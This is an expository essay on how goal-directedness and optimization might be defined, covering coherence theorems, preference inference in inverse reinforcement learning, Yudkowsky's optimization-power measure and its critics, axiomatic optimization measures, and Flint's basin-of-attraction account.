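Imagine a robot that can move between any two of three rooms, A, B and C, in one step, but always stays where it is. On the last step, it chooses A over B if it is in A, and B over A if it is in B. Both choices can be optimal only if A and B are equally valuable, and the same reasoning applies to C. So the robot's policy maximizes utility only if all three rooms have the same value, in which case every policy does. By contrast, a robot that heads for A from every room maximizes any utility function that ranks A first. According to the theorem, a policy is optimal only for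 utility functions that value all final states equally if and only if its choices conflict between every pair of final states, directly or through a chain of other states.

This seems to exclude the rock, but only if the rock could have gone elsewhere. If it can only stay put, then staying put is optimal whatever value each place has. Applying the theorem therefore requires a list of options, which Demski and Garrabrant found hard to supply for Emmy. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley from every slope also passes the test, because its movements fit a utility function that ranks the bottom first.

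The restriction also excludes some real goals. Someone who goes for a walk may care about the route and not about where she ends up. If the theorem counted value at each step, any policy would again be optimal for some set of values. *A simple toy coherence theorem* accepts this limit, and holds that coherence matters mainly when a system acts now to influence states much later. The proof also fails if the system is uncertain which state it is in.

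Another option is to measure preferences by what a system gives up. Suppose someone pays $1 to exchange an apple for an orange, and then $1 to exchange the orange for an apple. She now has the same fruit and $2 less. She may be maximizing a function of her trading history, but she can't be maximizing a function that depends only on her fruit and money and increases with money. Either she is irrational, she has no utility function over fruit, or she doesn't value extra money when the fruit is the same.

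John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, calls money in this example a "measuring stick of utility". It can serve as one because more of it is better, other things being equal, and because separate payments add up. A system prefers the orange to the apple if it gives up some money to trade the apple for the orange. By this measure, a rock has no preferences because it never pays for anything.

It is hard to find the measuring stick in a system nobody yet understands. Doing so would take a program that could pick out the resources even in a simulated world with strange physics. In our world, energy is an obvious candidate because it helps with a very wide range of goals. But a resource helps an agent only if the agent controls it, and an enemy's fuel makes things worse. Finding resources therefore seems to require a boundary around the agent, which is part of what the definition was meant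 to provide. Some systems might also want things that no resource helps them get. Wentworth answers that systems which waste resources will be bad at steering the world and so are less interesting, but describes this argument as intuitive, not mathematical.

One could also require the utility function to be simple. This would exclude the twitching robot, whose function has to contain the full list of its twitches, but not the rock, whose function could be "lie still unless pushed". *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* therefore compares explanations. It counts a system as goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts the system treats it as maximizing expected utility. For the robot, a program that just prints the twitches is shorter than one that also models the world and evaluates alternatives. The post also offers a version based on how much effort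 prediction takes. For example, asking which move would win is a much quicker way to predict a chess program than working through its code by hand. Shah objects that, for many people without technical training, the best available model of a laptop is that it pursues some goal.

### The same behaviour with opposite goals

Even if a system clearly has goals, its behaviour may not reveal which ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer someone's goals from their behaviour. They represent these goals by a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each state. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all the person's skill, bias and error. The pair (*p*, R) fits a policy π if *p*(R) = π.

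Suppose a woman drinks coffee every morning and tea every evening. She may prefer tea at both times but, half asleep in the morning, reach for the nearer jar, which contains coffee. The last two rows of the table give this explanation and its reverse. The first three rows give the simple pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann construct for any policy.

| Pair | How the planner chooses | Morning rewards (coffee, tea) | Evening rewards (coffee, tea) |
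|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Highest reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Anti-rational | Lowest reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Constant | Coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, whatever the rewards | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Intended | Nearer jar in the morning, highest reward in the evening | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Intended, reversed | Nearer jar in the morning, lowest reward in the evening | 0, −1 | 0, −1 |

All five pairs predict the same drinks, but they would lead a helpful assistant to act differently. With the rational pair, the assistant would bring coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, and with the anti-rational pair it would do the opposite. With the intended pair it would bring tea at both times, and with the reverse of that pair it would bring coffee at both times. With the constant pair, it doesn't matter what the assistant brings.

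These pairs are only a small sample, because any reward function fits any policy when paired with a planner that ignores rewards and produces that policy. Observing more behavior doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. They also apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible. Nobody can rule out that reward function without making assumptions about the planner.

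This differs from the more familiar ambiguity that remains when the planner is known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that behaviour in one environment can't distinguish a reward function *r* from

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β · E[Φ(s′)]

Here *s* is the current state, *s′* is the next one, β is the weight on future rewards, E is the average over possible next states, and Φ can be any bounded function of the state. The change raises the value of every option in state *s* by the same amount, Φ(s), so it never alters a choice. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that watching the agent in a second environment that works differently enough can remove this ambiguity, except for an unknown constant. But watching her in a second environment can't show whether the woman reaches for coffee because she likes it or because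 she is half asleep.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. If a pair fits a policy, applying its planner to its reward function generates that policy. A few more lines of code then produce the rational, anti-rational and constant pairs from the policy. So if the simplest pair that fits takes a million bits and the extra lines take 200, each of these three pairs takes at most 1,000,200 bits.

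The intended pair has no such guarantee, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is probably much longer, because it has to specify every bias and how strong it is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include such details and settle which behaviours count as mistakes. People disagree about that between cultures, within them and even with their own earlier judgements.

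This part of the argument is a conjecture. The intended pair contains information that the policy doesn't, but the shortest program for the policy might still compute the intended pair first. The argument also seems to prove too much. One could "explain" the history of the universe with empty starting conditions and a law that lists everything that happens, yet few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

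The reversed pair is a more serious problem because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. Flipping the sign of the reward function and making the planner seek low scores instead of high ones takes only a few extra bits. Even if the intended pair were the simplest of all, its opposite would be almost as simple. Physicists can ignore a double negation in a law because it doesn't change their predictions. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* points out that the sign is crucial here, because people look for preferences in order to satisfy them.

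Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still favours the constant pair, which takes hardly any longer to run than the policy. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude the first three rows of the table, but a pair that used the constant planner in some states and the rational planner in others could still meet the requirement. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the intended pair is the single character "0", but they would already have to know the pair.

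### Which extra assumptions help

The most common solution is to assume a planner. Many methods assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Better actions are then more likely, and occasional mistakes have little effect on the inferred preferences. But a mistake that someone makes every morning looks like a preference, so using these methods would lead us to conclude that the woman likes coffee. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it is well known that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications.

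A less demanding assumption is that people improve with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) model someone who starts out choosing badly and gets better. In one version her average regret shrinks towards zero, and in the other her behaviour approaches noisy rationality. They prove guarantees for some ways of inferring her preferences, and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Their approach wouldn't help with inferring preferences from a habit that never improves.

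Researchers can also learn the planner from cases where they already know what people want, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes. They then need a source for those known preferences and must assume that people make similar mistakes in other cases. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that an earlier attempt to learn the planner and the reward function in separate steps ran into significant practical difficulties.

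Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for assumptions that observation can't supply. People must share some of these, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) suggests giving an algorithm a few labelled examples, such as a case of the social security effect marked as a bias. In the optimistic scenario, these labels let the algorithm interpret psychology papers, fiction and Wikipedia, and learn the rest from them. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. The algorithm could then predict what psychologists write without learning what a preference is. Greater intelligence wouldn't fix this, because the algorithm would still lack information about how people distinguish preferences, beliefs and biases.

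Looking inside the system also helps, but it requires its own assumptions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand against Bob, who is betting confidently. She calls instead of folding. She may want the money and have concluded from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will. We could tell which by looking at her algorithm. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. But this works only if the variables in the program represent what their names suggest, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

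*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that some predictions about how people would act if circumstances changed hold even when their rewards and beliefs are only partly known. Such partial knowledge may be enough for an economist forecasting behaviour, but not for an assistant that has to decide whether to bring coffee or tea.

A goal therefore has to exclude some of the things the system could have done, not just fit what it did. It also has to come with an account of how the system pursues it, so that an observer can tell success from failure. A thermostat with a stuck switch maximizes its trivial utility function as perfectly as a working thermostat does, but the stuck switch is a fault if the goal is to keep the room at 22.5 °C.

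## Can optimization be measured by how unlikely the outcome was?

A working thermostat differs from a stuck one partly in what would have happened without it. On a cold day, a room seldom stays near 22.5 °C unless something keeps it there. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power depends on comparisons like this.

### From ranks to bits

Suppose that eight outcomes are equally likely by default, and a system achieves the second best. Two of the eight are at least as good, so the default probability of doing at least this well is 2/8, or 1/4, which is worth two bits. In general, if p(y) is the default probability of outcome *y*, the optimization power of achieving outcome *x* is

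OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(y)

where the sum covers every outcome *y* that is at least as good as *x*.

The sum includes all these outcomes because a single outcome can be very improbable without any optimization. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a billion, but one of them has to come up. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. As Yudkowsky notes in *Measuring Optimization Power*, someone would have to randomly reorder the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. The logarithm also makes independent successes add up. If a system hits a one-in-four target, worth two bits, and a one-in-eight target, worth three, the default probability of doing at least as well at both is 1/32, which is worth five bits.

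A lucky guess can score as highly as an informed choice. Opening a four-digit padlock on the first try has a default probability of 1 in 10,000, so it scores about 13.3 bits whether the person knew the code or guessed it. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also score each action by the average number of bits of the outcomes it might lead to. Entering the known code still scores 13.3 bits, but a random guess scores about a thousandth of a bit because it almost always leaves the lock shut.

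Yudkowsky also wanted to use the measure as evidence of an optimizer, since an outcome that would be very surprising without one suggests that one is present. A reader of the essay objected that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values, because the strength of the evidence also depends on how likely the outcome would be with an optimizer present. Suppose that any optimizer in the area would be certain to achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits would then show that no optimizer was present, even though an outcome at least that good had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring without one.

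### The bottle cap and the liver

In 2018, Daniel Filan gave two counterexamples aimed at any definition that compares what happened with what would have happened if the system had been absent or had acted randomly. In one, suppose an open bottle would keep its water through a week in a rucksack one time in a thousand. A cap that keeps the water in then scores about ten bits of optimization. But the cap is only a rigid object, and whoever designed it did the optimizing.

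Yudkowsky's answer is that talk of goals isn't useful for a bottle cap, because "a rigid disc that fits the neck of the bottle" explains everything the cap does. Filan was uneasy with this answer because someone who has a program's source code can predict what the program will do without mentioning goals, yet it may still be an optimizer, perhaps a flawed one.

The test that excludes the cap wrongly counts the liver as an optimizer of bank balances. The liver makes a high bank balance much more likely, and given how the rest of the body works, it is hard to think of anything else it could do that would raise the balance much further. It is also too complicated a chemical system for a short mechanical description to replace talk of optimization. Filan thinks it is better to say that the liver removes toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion, even if this predicts its behaviour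 less precisely.

The liver affects its owner's bank balance only by keeping the owner healthy, so health seems to be its real target. But this reasoning relies on knowing how the liver affects the balance, and the measure uses only the probabilities of final outcomes. Filan concluded that a definition should refer to the algorithm inside the system, while Flint looks at how a system responds to disturbances.

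Altair's *Draft introduction to optimization* offers a variant that excludes the cap. It subtracts the score of the starting state from the score of the final state and calls the difference relative optimization. A capped bottle is full at the start and at the end, so the difference is zero. But it is also zero for a thermostat that holds a room at its set temperature. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* still lists the bottle cap as a difficult case, because a very small change can greatly reduce the number of states a system might end up in without adding anything we would call an optimizer.

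### Where do the default probabilities come from?

Yudkowsky describes the default as how probable events are "in the absence of optimization". Altair (2012), in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, found this phrase hard to make precise. It could mean that the matter making up the optimizer is gone, that the matter is there but does nothing, or that the optimizer never existed. These are fairly easy to imagine for a program in a box, but much harder for natural selection or a forest fire, which Altair also counts as an optimizer. All three readings also require already knowing which part of the world is the optimizer, so the measure can't be used to find it.

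A reader suggested using random noise in place of the optimizer's output as the baseline. If a computer affects the world only through a network cable, the baseline would treat every possible signal on the cable as equally likely. This separates intelligence from physical strength. A paralysed person doesn't score lower for being unable to raise an arm, because no signal from the brain would raise it. Altair replied that random output makes a poor baseline because it can be very destructive. A car whose controls receive random signals jerks around and hits things, so a parked car would look skilled at avoiding collisions by comparison.

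The choice of default can change the score completely. *Draft introduction to optimization* describes probes that land on a foggy planet and roll to the bottom of its craters. Suppose the crater floors make up 1% of the surface. For someone who expects the probes to stay where they land, a probe that ends up on a crater floor has achieved about 6.6 bits. For someone with a map of the craters, it has achieved almost none. For a rocket that flies home from the same planet, Altair considers three defaults:

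- The rocket is equally likely to be anywhere in the region of space that contains both planets.
- All outcomes that release the energy in its fuel are equally likely.
- All orbits that have this energy and pass through the launch site are equally likely.

Each assumes more knowledge than the one before and makes the safe return less surprising. Altair accepts that there isn't always an objective way to choose.

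People's own abilities can also affect the default. Yudkowsky points out that a solution people find obvious seems probable to them, so they give little credit for it, even if a chimpanzee would hardly ever find it. He thought this helped explain why many people in 2008 said that machines weren't intelligent at all.

### Does knowing more make a system less of an optimizer?

The map of the craters reduced the probes' score to almost nothing. In a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objects that this can't be right in general. If you wrote an optimization algorithm, you would know where it would end up, but it would still be an optimization algorithm. By this measure, nothing would count as an optimizer to someone with complete knowledge. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* suggested that playing checkers no longer takes any optimization power, since a program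 can now provably play it correctly. Other readers thought it very odd that a problem should stop being an optimization problem once someone has solved it.

Altair replied to Baker that the measure is how surprised you would be by the outcome if you believed that no optimizer was present. Knowing about the optimizer makes you expect it to succeed, but doesn't change this measurement. Another participant gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the probability that the room would be tidy without the robot is 1/2,048, then tidying it is worth 11 bits. The more confident someone is that the room would have stayed untidy, the higher the score they give the robot. To avoid imaginary worlds, one could set up the same messy room twice and put the robot in it only once.

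This experiment makes the comparison more objective, but it doesn't supply the probabilities. If both rooms start out identical and the laws of physics are deterministic, the room without the robot has only one possible final state. If that state is untidy, the default probability of a tidy room is zero and the robot's score is infinite. If it is tidy, the robot's score is zero. Getting a figure like 11 bits requires repeating the experiment in many slightly different rooms, and the figure depends on which rooms the experimenter includes. The experiment also makes the bottle cap count as an optimizer again, since bottles with and without caps end up very differently.

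One critic in the same discussion argued that finding the right default distribution "is the entire problem". Tacos are easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so a good default must make them less likely in the desert. But to construct that default, we must already know how hard each task is, which is close to what we wanted to measure.

### Hard to find, or good to have?

Even with an agreed default, the number of bits may not be what people care about. Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, objected that it measures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. He argued that we need not fear an AI system whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. Some readers saw this as an advantage of the measure. Suppose solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit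 is then enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01, because the problem leaves little room for improvement and not because the system is a weak optimizer.

The measure also counts an outcome as "hard to find" only if random guessing is unlikely to find it. A person who knows the code of an eight-digit padlock scores 26.6 bits for opening it, twice as many as for a four-digit one, though she only has to turn four more dials. Another reader of Armstrong's post compared subtraction with finding values that make a complicated logical formula true, which is much harder in general. If the problems are chosen so that a random guess has the same chance of success in both, a pocket calculator scores as highly as a machine that could solve any such formula.

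The measure also ignores the size of utilities. In 2012 Altair compared two optimizers that achieve the same utility and leave the same share of probability on better outcomes. If the outcomes that one of them missed were vastly better, its performance seems less impressive, but both score the same number of bits. Altair tentatively proposed dividing the rate at which expected utility grows by the size of the expected utility. The result then depends on an arbitrary zero point. A rise from 10 to 11 scores 0.1, but adding 90 to every utility, which changes no preference, turns it into a rise from 100 to 101, which scores 0.01. Altair suggested that zero might have a natural meaning, as the state of having no resources.

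Altair has since gone back to orderings. On this view, optimization only requires the state to move up an ordering, and only agents need utilities, because they have to choose between actions with uncertain results. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) replies that almost every interesting environment involves chance. If one agent gets either the best or the third-best outcome, and another gets either the second-best or the fourth-best, an ordering may not determine which of them optimizes more. Averaging each agent's bits gives an answer, but it treats bits as a reward to maximize, and this reward may not match the agent's own preferences.

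MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give a simple example of such a mismatch in *Optimisation measures*. Three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. The middle outcome is worth log₂(3/2), or about 0.58 bits, the best is worth log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and the worst is worth nothing. Consider two actions:

- One brings about the middle outcome for certain. It has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits.
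- The other is an even gamble between the worst and best outcomes. It has an expected utility of 2 and scores half of 1.58, or 0.79 bits.

The gamble is the worse action but gets the higher score. It is even worse than doing nothing, which has an expected utility of 7/3, or about 2.33. Doing nothing scores 0.72 bits on average, which is also more than the 0.58 bits for the certain middle outcome. Averaging bits amounts to replacing the utilities 0, 3 and 4 with 0, 0.58 and 1.58, which puts the middle outcome closer to the worst than to the best.

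### Utility as the length of a description

Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connects utility with bits in a way that keeps the two in step. In information theory, an efficient code gives short descriptions to probable things, so that something with probability P takes −log₂ P bits to describe. Wentworth converts the utility function into a probability distribution in which better outcomes are more probable. Using powers of 2, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* does, this distribution is

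M(x) = 2^u(x) / Z

where Z is the sum of 2^u(y) over all outcomes *y*, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. It isn't a prediction. It describes a world in which good outcomes are common. In a code designed for that world, outcome *x* takes log₂ Z − u(x) bits. Since Z is fixed, each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit. Maximizing expected utility is therefore the same as minimizing the expected length of the description.

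In the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, the powers of 2 are 1, 8 and 16, so M gives the outcomes probabilities of 1/25, 8/25 and 16/25. Their descriptions take about 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The certain middle outcome takes 1.64 bits, and the gamble takes 2.64 on average. The action with the higher expected utility therefore has the shorter average description, and the gap of one bit equals the gap between the expected utilities of 3 and 2.

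But doubling the utilities to 0, 6 and 8 changes no preference, yet the descriptions then take about 8.33, 2.33 and 0.33 bits, and the gap between the two actions becomes two bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel conclude that the extra bits are just the extra units of expected utility, so this is not a useful way to measure optimization.

The equivalence may still help people think about what a maximizer does. The expected length of the description is the sum of the unpredictability of the actual outcomes and the distance between their distribution and M. So one can picture a maximizer as making the world resemble a particular model. A reader warned against concluding that strong preferences always shrink the world to a few states. Suppose describing the world takes 100 bits, and someone hates a quarter of the possible states and likes the rest equally. Avoiding the hated states only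 reduces the description from 100 bits to 99.58, however much she hates them.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) also uses probabilities that grow exponentially with value. It defines an optimizer as a function that takes a target *g*, a starting distribution *p* and an amount of optimizing power *k*, and returns a new distribution. When *k* is zero, the distribution doesn't change. As *k* grows, the expected value of the target never falls, and it approaches the highest value possible. One example, the Boltzmann optimizer, makes the new probability of each state proportional to p(x)·e^(k·g(x)). Starting from the three equally likely outcomes with *k* = ln 2 (about 0.69), it produces the probabilities 1/25, 8/25 and 16/25.

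Here too the amount of optimization depends on the scale, because doubling *k* has the same effect as doubling every value of *g*. The definition also permits an optimizer that jumps to the best outcome as soon as *k* is above zero, so the same *k* can mean a slight shift in probability for one optimizer and certainty for another. The definition is enough for what Cross and colleagues want to prove, which concerns the limit of unlimited power, but it doesn't provide a way to compare two actual systems.

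### Six conditions and what they imply

Before looking for a general proof, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to repair Yudkowsky's formula, which uses the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. They instead used the share of default expected utility that comes from those outcomes, with the worst outcome's utility set to zero. The resulting score doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities, but it does depend on how bad the worst outcome is, even if that outcome can't happen. In the example, the best outcome scores 0.81 bits. Adding an outcome with utility −1,000 and probability zero raises that score to 1.58 bits.

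Their six formal conditions apply to a measure that takes three inputs, the default distribution *p*, the distribution *q* that results from an action, and the utility function *u*:

1. **Continuity:** small changes in the inputs cause only small changes in the score.
2. **Scaling:** multiplying all utilities by the same positive number makes no difference.
3. **Translation:** adding the same number to all utilities makes no difference.
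4. **Zero:** the score is zero whenever *q* has the same expected utility as *p*.
5. **Strict monotonicity:** if one action leads to higher expected utility than another, it has a higher score.
6. **Convex-linearity:** if *q* is a mixture of two distributions, its score is the average of their scores, weighted by their shares in the mixture.

Yudkowsky's measure meets the second, third and sixth conditions. It violates strict monotonicity, as the gamble shows, and it violates the zero condition because it gives 0.72 bits for doing nothing. It also isn't continuous. If the utility of the middle outcome rises from 3 to 4, the best outcome scores 1.58 bits until the two tie, then drops to 0.58.

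The main steps of the proof are short. By convex-linearity, the score of an action must be an average of scores for single outcomes. By strict monotonicity, these scores must rank all gambles exactly as *u* does, and by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem this is possible only if they are *u* itself with a different zero and scale. The zero condition then fixes the zero point at the default's expected utility. Every measure that meets all six conditions therefore has the form

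OP(p, q, u) = c · (expected utility under q − expected utility under p)

where *c* is a positive number that can depend on *p* and *u* but not on *q*. To satisfy the scaling condition, *c* must halve whenever the utilities double. One could, for instance, divide by the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes.

This leaves some freedom, because *c* can carry information about the situation. Readers of both *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested dividing by the standard deviation of utility, which measures how widely it varies. Using the standard deviation under the default distribution meets all six conditions, as long as the default outcomes differ in utility. The certain middle outcome then scores 0.39, meaning that it is 0.39 standard deviations better than the default, and the gamble scores −0.20. These scores can be useful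 for comparing performance on different tasks, but within any one task they rank actions just as expected utility does, with all the differences multiplied by the same amount. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a measure that would do for optimization what Shannon's did for information, and they regard the proof as moderately strong evidence that the six conditions don't allow one.

### Counting the least disturbance

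Garrabrant's proposal, which gives up convex-linearity, is to measure how much an action changes the world, whatever its goal, and then to count only the least change that would have achieved a result at least as good. Any further change is wasted motion. *Optimisation measures* uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence as its measure of change:

D(p‖p′) = Σ p(x) · log₂(p(x) / p′(x))

D(*p*‖*p′*) is zero when the two distributions are the same, and grows as *p′* gives less probability to outcomes that were likely under *p*. An action's score is the smallest value of D(*p*‖*p′*) among all distributions *p′* with at least as much expected utility as the action achieves.

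The certain middle outcome has to be compared with distributions whose expected utility is at least 3. The one closest to the default of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 is 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, at a distance of about 0.14 bits. Making the middle outcome certain changes the distribution much more than is needed to reach that expected utility. An action that lowers expected utility gets a negative score, whose size is the smallest change needed to get back to a result as good as the default. For the gamble, raising the probability of the best outcome from 1/2 to 7/12 is enough, which gives a score of about −0.02.

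| Action | Expected utility | Yudkowsky (average bits) | Standard deviations above default | Garrabrant (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.33 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Even gamble on worst and best | 2 | 0.79 | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| Best outcome for certain | 4 | 1.58 | 0.98 | Infinite |

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel prove that Garrabrant's measure meets the other five conditions, and they find it "not obviously weird". However, it gives a rather weird result in the last row of the table, where anyone who reliably turns three coins to heads has infinite optimization power. Only one distribution has an expected utility of 4, and it gives zero probability to outcomes that are possible under the default, which makes the divergence infinite. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, D(p′‖p), would give 1.58 bits, the same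 as Yudkowsky's measure. The proposal allows other measures of change, so this problem may be easy to fix.

A more lasting drawback of giving up convex-linearity is that Garrabrant's measure applies to whole distributions and can't be calculated by averaging scores for single outcomes. To use it, an observer who has seen a system act only once would first have to work out what else the system might have done.

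Yudkowsky's original essay contains another way to respect expected utility. If the utility function is known, we can measure how improbably good a plan is compared with all possible plans, instead of measuring this for an outcome. The certain middle outcome would then always score at least as highly as the gamble. This requires a default distribution over plans. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from a uniform distribution over policies and treats "optimization pressure" as a parameter that controls how far an agent may depart from it. A uniform distribution is easy to write down, but it depends on how we divide possible behaviour into policies.

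Some people would reject the fourth and fifth conditions instead. A reader of *Optimisation measures* compared getting a menial job with robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity gives it the higher score, although the robbery may be much harder. The conditions make sense if a measure should credit only useful results, but not if it should reflect difficulty. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also have doubts about the project, because utility functions may already measure optimization directly, or Altair may be right that orderings are enough, in which case a measure doesn't need to respect expected utility.

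The proof also can't help decide which things are optimizers, because it takes the default distribution and the utility function as given. If a full bottle has higher utility than an empty one and the default is a bottle without a cap, adding a cap raises expected utility, so any measure that meets the fourth and fifth conditions must give the cap a positive score.

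## Is an optimizer a system that reaches its target despite disturbances?

Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* is based on where a system goes from many starting points and after disturbances, so it doesn't need a default distribution. It distinguishes builders, who put back a wall that someone knocks down, from a bottle cap, which raises the chance that water stays in the bottle but does nothing about water that is already outside.

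Flint calls the set of all states a system could be in its configuration space. This space contains a basin of attraction, which contains a much smaller target set. The system is an optimizing system if it tends to move from any state in the basin towards the target set, and keeps this tendency when something disturbs it on the way. When a house is being built, the system has to include the builders as well as the house. Likewise, when a computer minimizes a function of x, Flint takes the configurations to be arrangements of the computer's atoms rather than values of x, because the values alone would leave out whatever changes them.

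### Finding the square root of two

Flint's first example is a short program that finds √2 by minimizing (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is √2. At each step, the program calculates the slope of this function, 4x(x² − 2), and moves its estimate a little way downhill:

new x = x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2) = x(1.008 − 0.004x²)

The program stops when the slope is less than a hundred-millionth. From a starting estimate of 1, it goes to 1.004, then 1.008, and reaches about 1.29 after 100 steps. If someone overwrites the estimate with 10 at that point, the next estimates are 6.08, 5.23 and 4.70, and the program still finishes within a billionth of √2, roughly a hundred steps later than it would have. This is unusual, because overwriting a variable in a running program normally has no effect, crashes the program or makes its answer wrong.

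Flint takes the basin to be every number the computer can store. The formula gives a different result:

| Starting estimate | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Rises to √2 |
| −1 | Falls to −√2 |
| 0 | Stops at once, because the slope there is zero |
| 20 | Jumps to −11.84 and settles at −√2 |
| 22 | Jumps to −20.42, then to 13.46, and settles at √2 |
| 23 | Jumps to −25.48, then to 40.51, and grows until the program crashes |

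Beyond about 15.9, the step carries the estimate past zero. Beyond about 22.4, the estimate lands further from zero than it started, so each step is longer than the last.

The definition can accommodate this. One could add −√2 to the target set, since its square is also 2, or restrict the basin to positive numbers below 15.9, leaving out a sliver at each end. Flint expects every basin to have an edge, and says that a system pushed beyond it "dies". But knowing what the program is for isn't enough to find that edge. Reducing the step from 0.001 to 0.0001 moves the outer edge from 22.4 to about 70.7, though the program takes about ten times as long.

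### A ball, a robot and a tree

A ball in a valley is also an optimizing system. It reaches the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone moves or kicks it on the way, but not if it is turned into a cube. Flint adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball alone stops there, but a good enough robot lifts it over. Flint concludes that the system with the robot optimizes more strongly, and that there is a continuous range of cases between the two.

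Optimizing systems differ first in what he calls robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. A system that is more robust to some disturbances can be more fragile to others. Changing a single bit in the robot's memory might disable it, whereas hardly any microscopic change would stop a ball from rolling. Disabling the robot may do little harm, since the ball still rolls down if nothing blocks it. Reversing a sign in the robot's code would be worse, because the robot would then carry the ball to the highest point.

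Flint calls an optimizing system retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target. A robot that moves a vase is retargetable, because its destination is stored in a few memory cells. The ball alone isn't retargetable, because giving it a new destination means reshaping the valley.

He also asks how far a system divides into an optimizing part and an optimized part, which he calls duality. The robot and the vase separate easily. The robot can deal with a displaced vase but perhaps not with a cut wire.

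A tree doesn't divide in this way. Flint imagines one in a sealed space 100 metres across, with soil and air. Its target set contains every arrangement of the atoms in which the tree has reached full size, and the basin includes seeds, saplings and stumps. If someone cuts off a branch, the tree still reaches full size, but in a different shape. Natural selection explains how the seed came to exist, but it isn't part of the sealed space, so it isn't what does the optimizing there. The tree's DNA is a better candidate, but every cell has its own copy, so damaging a few copies makes little difference, and DNA does nothing without the cell around it. To retarget the tree, for instance to grow leaves of another shape, someone would have to change the genes in all its cells.

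### Billiard balls and satellites

According to Flint, billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimizing system, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. But this assumes that the target is a particular arrangement. If the target set contains every state in which the balls are at rest, the table reaches it from any start, and does so again after any push. That set is also tiny compared with all the combinations of positions and speeds the balls could have. In comments that a colleague posted under *The ground of optimization*, a researcher at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory suggested a third target, having the balls in the pockets. Without friction, nearly every ball would eventually drop into one, so one could treat friction as a disturbance that keeps the table from reaching that target.

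The essay appears to contradict itself about a similar case, a satellite in orbit. It first says that the satellite is not an optimizing system, because a nudge moves it into a new orbit and it doesn't return to the old one. Later, it uses a satellite in orbit to illustrate a "limit cycle", a target set that the system loops through forever. The first claim is right for a satellite without engines. A satellite's orbit repeats, but a limit cycle must also draw in nearby paths, and the orbits near the satellite's only repeat themselves. A pendulum clock is a better illustration, because its mechanism restores the usual swing after a nudge.

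A satellite that fires thrusters to correct its course has a limit cycle, and is an optimizing system with its planned orbit as the target. If a satellite in low orbit has no thrusters, air resistance gradually brings it down, and the target is then wreckage on the ground. So we can't say whether something is an optimizing system until we specify a target set and draw a boundary around the system.

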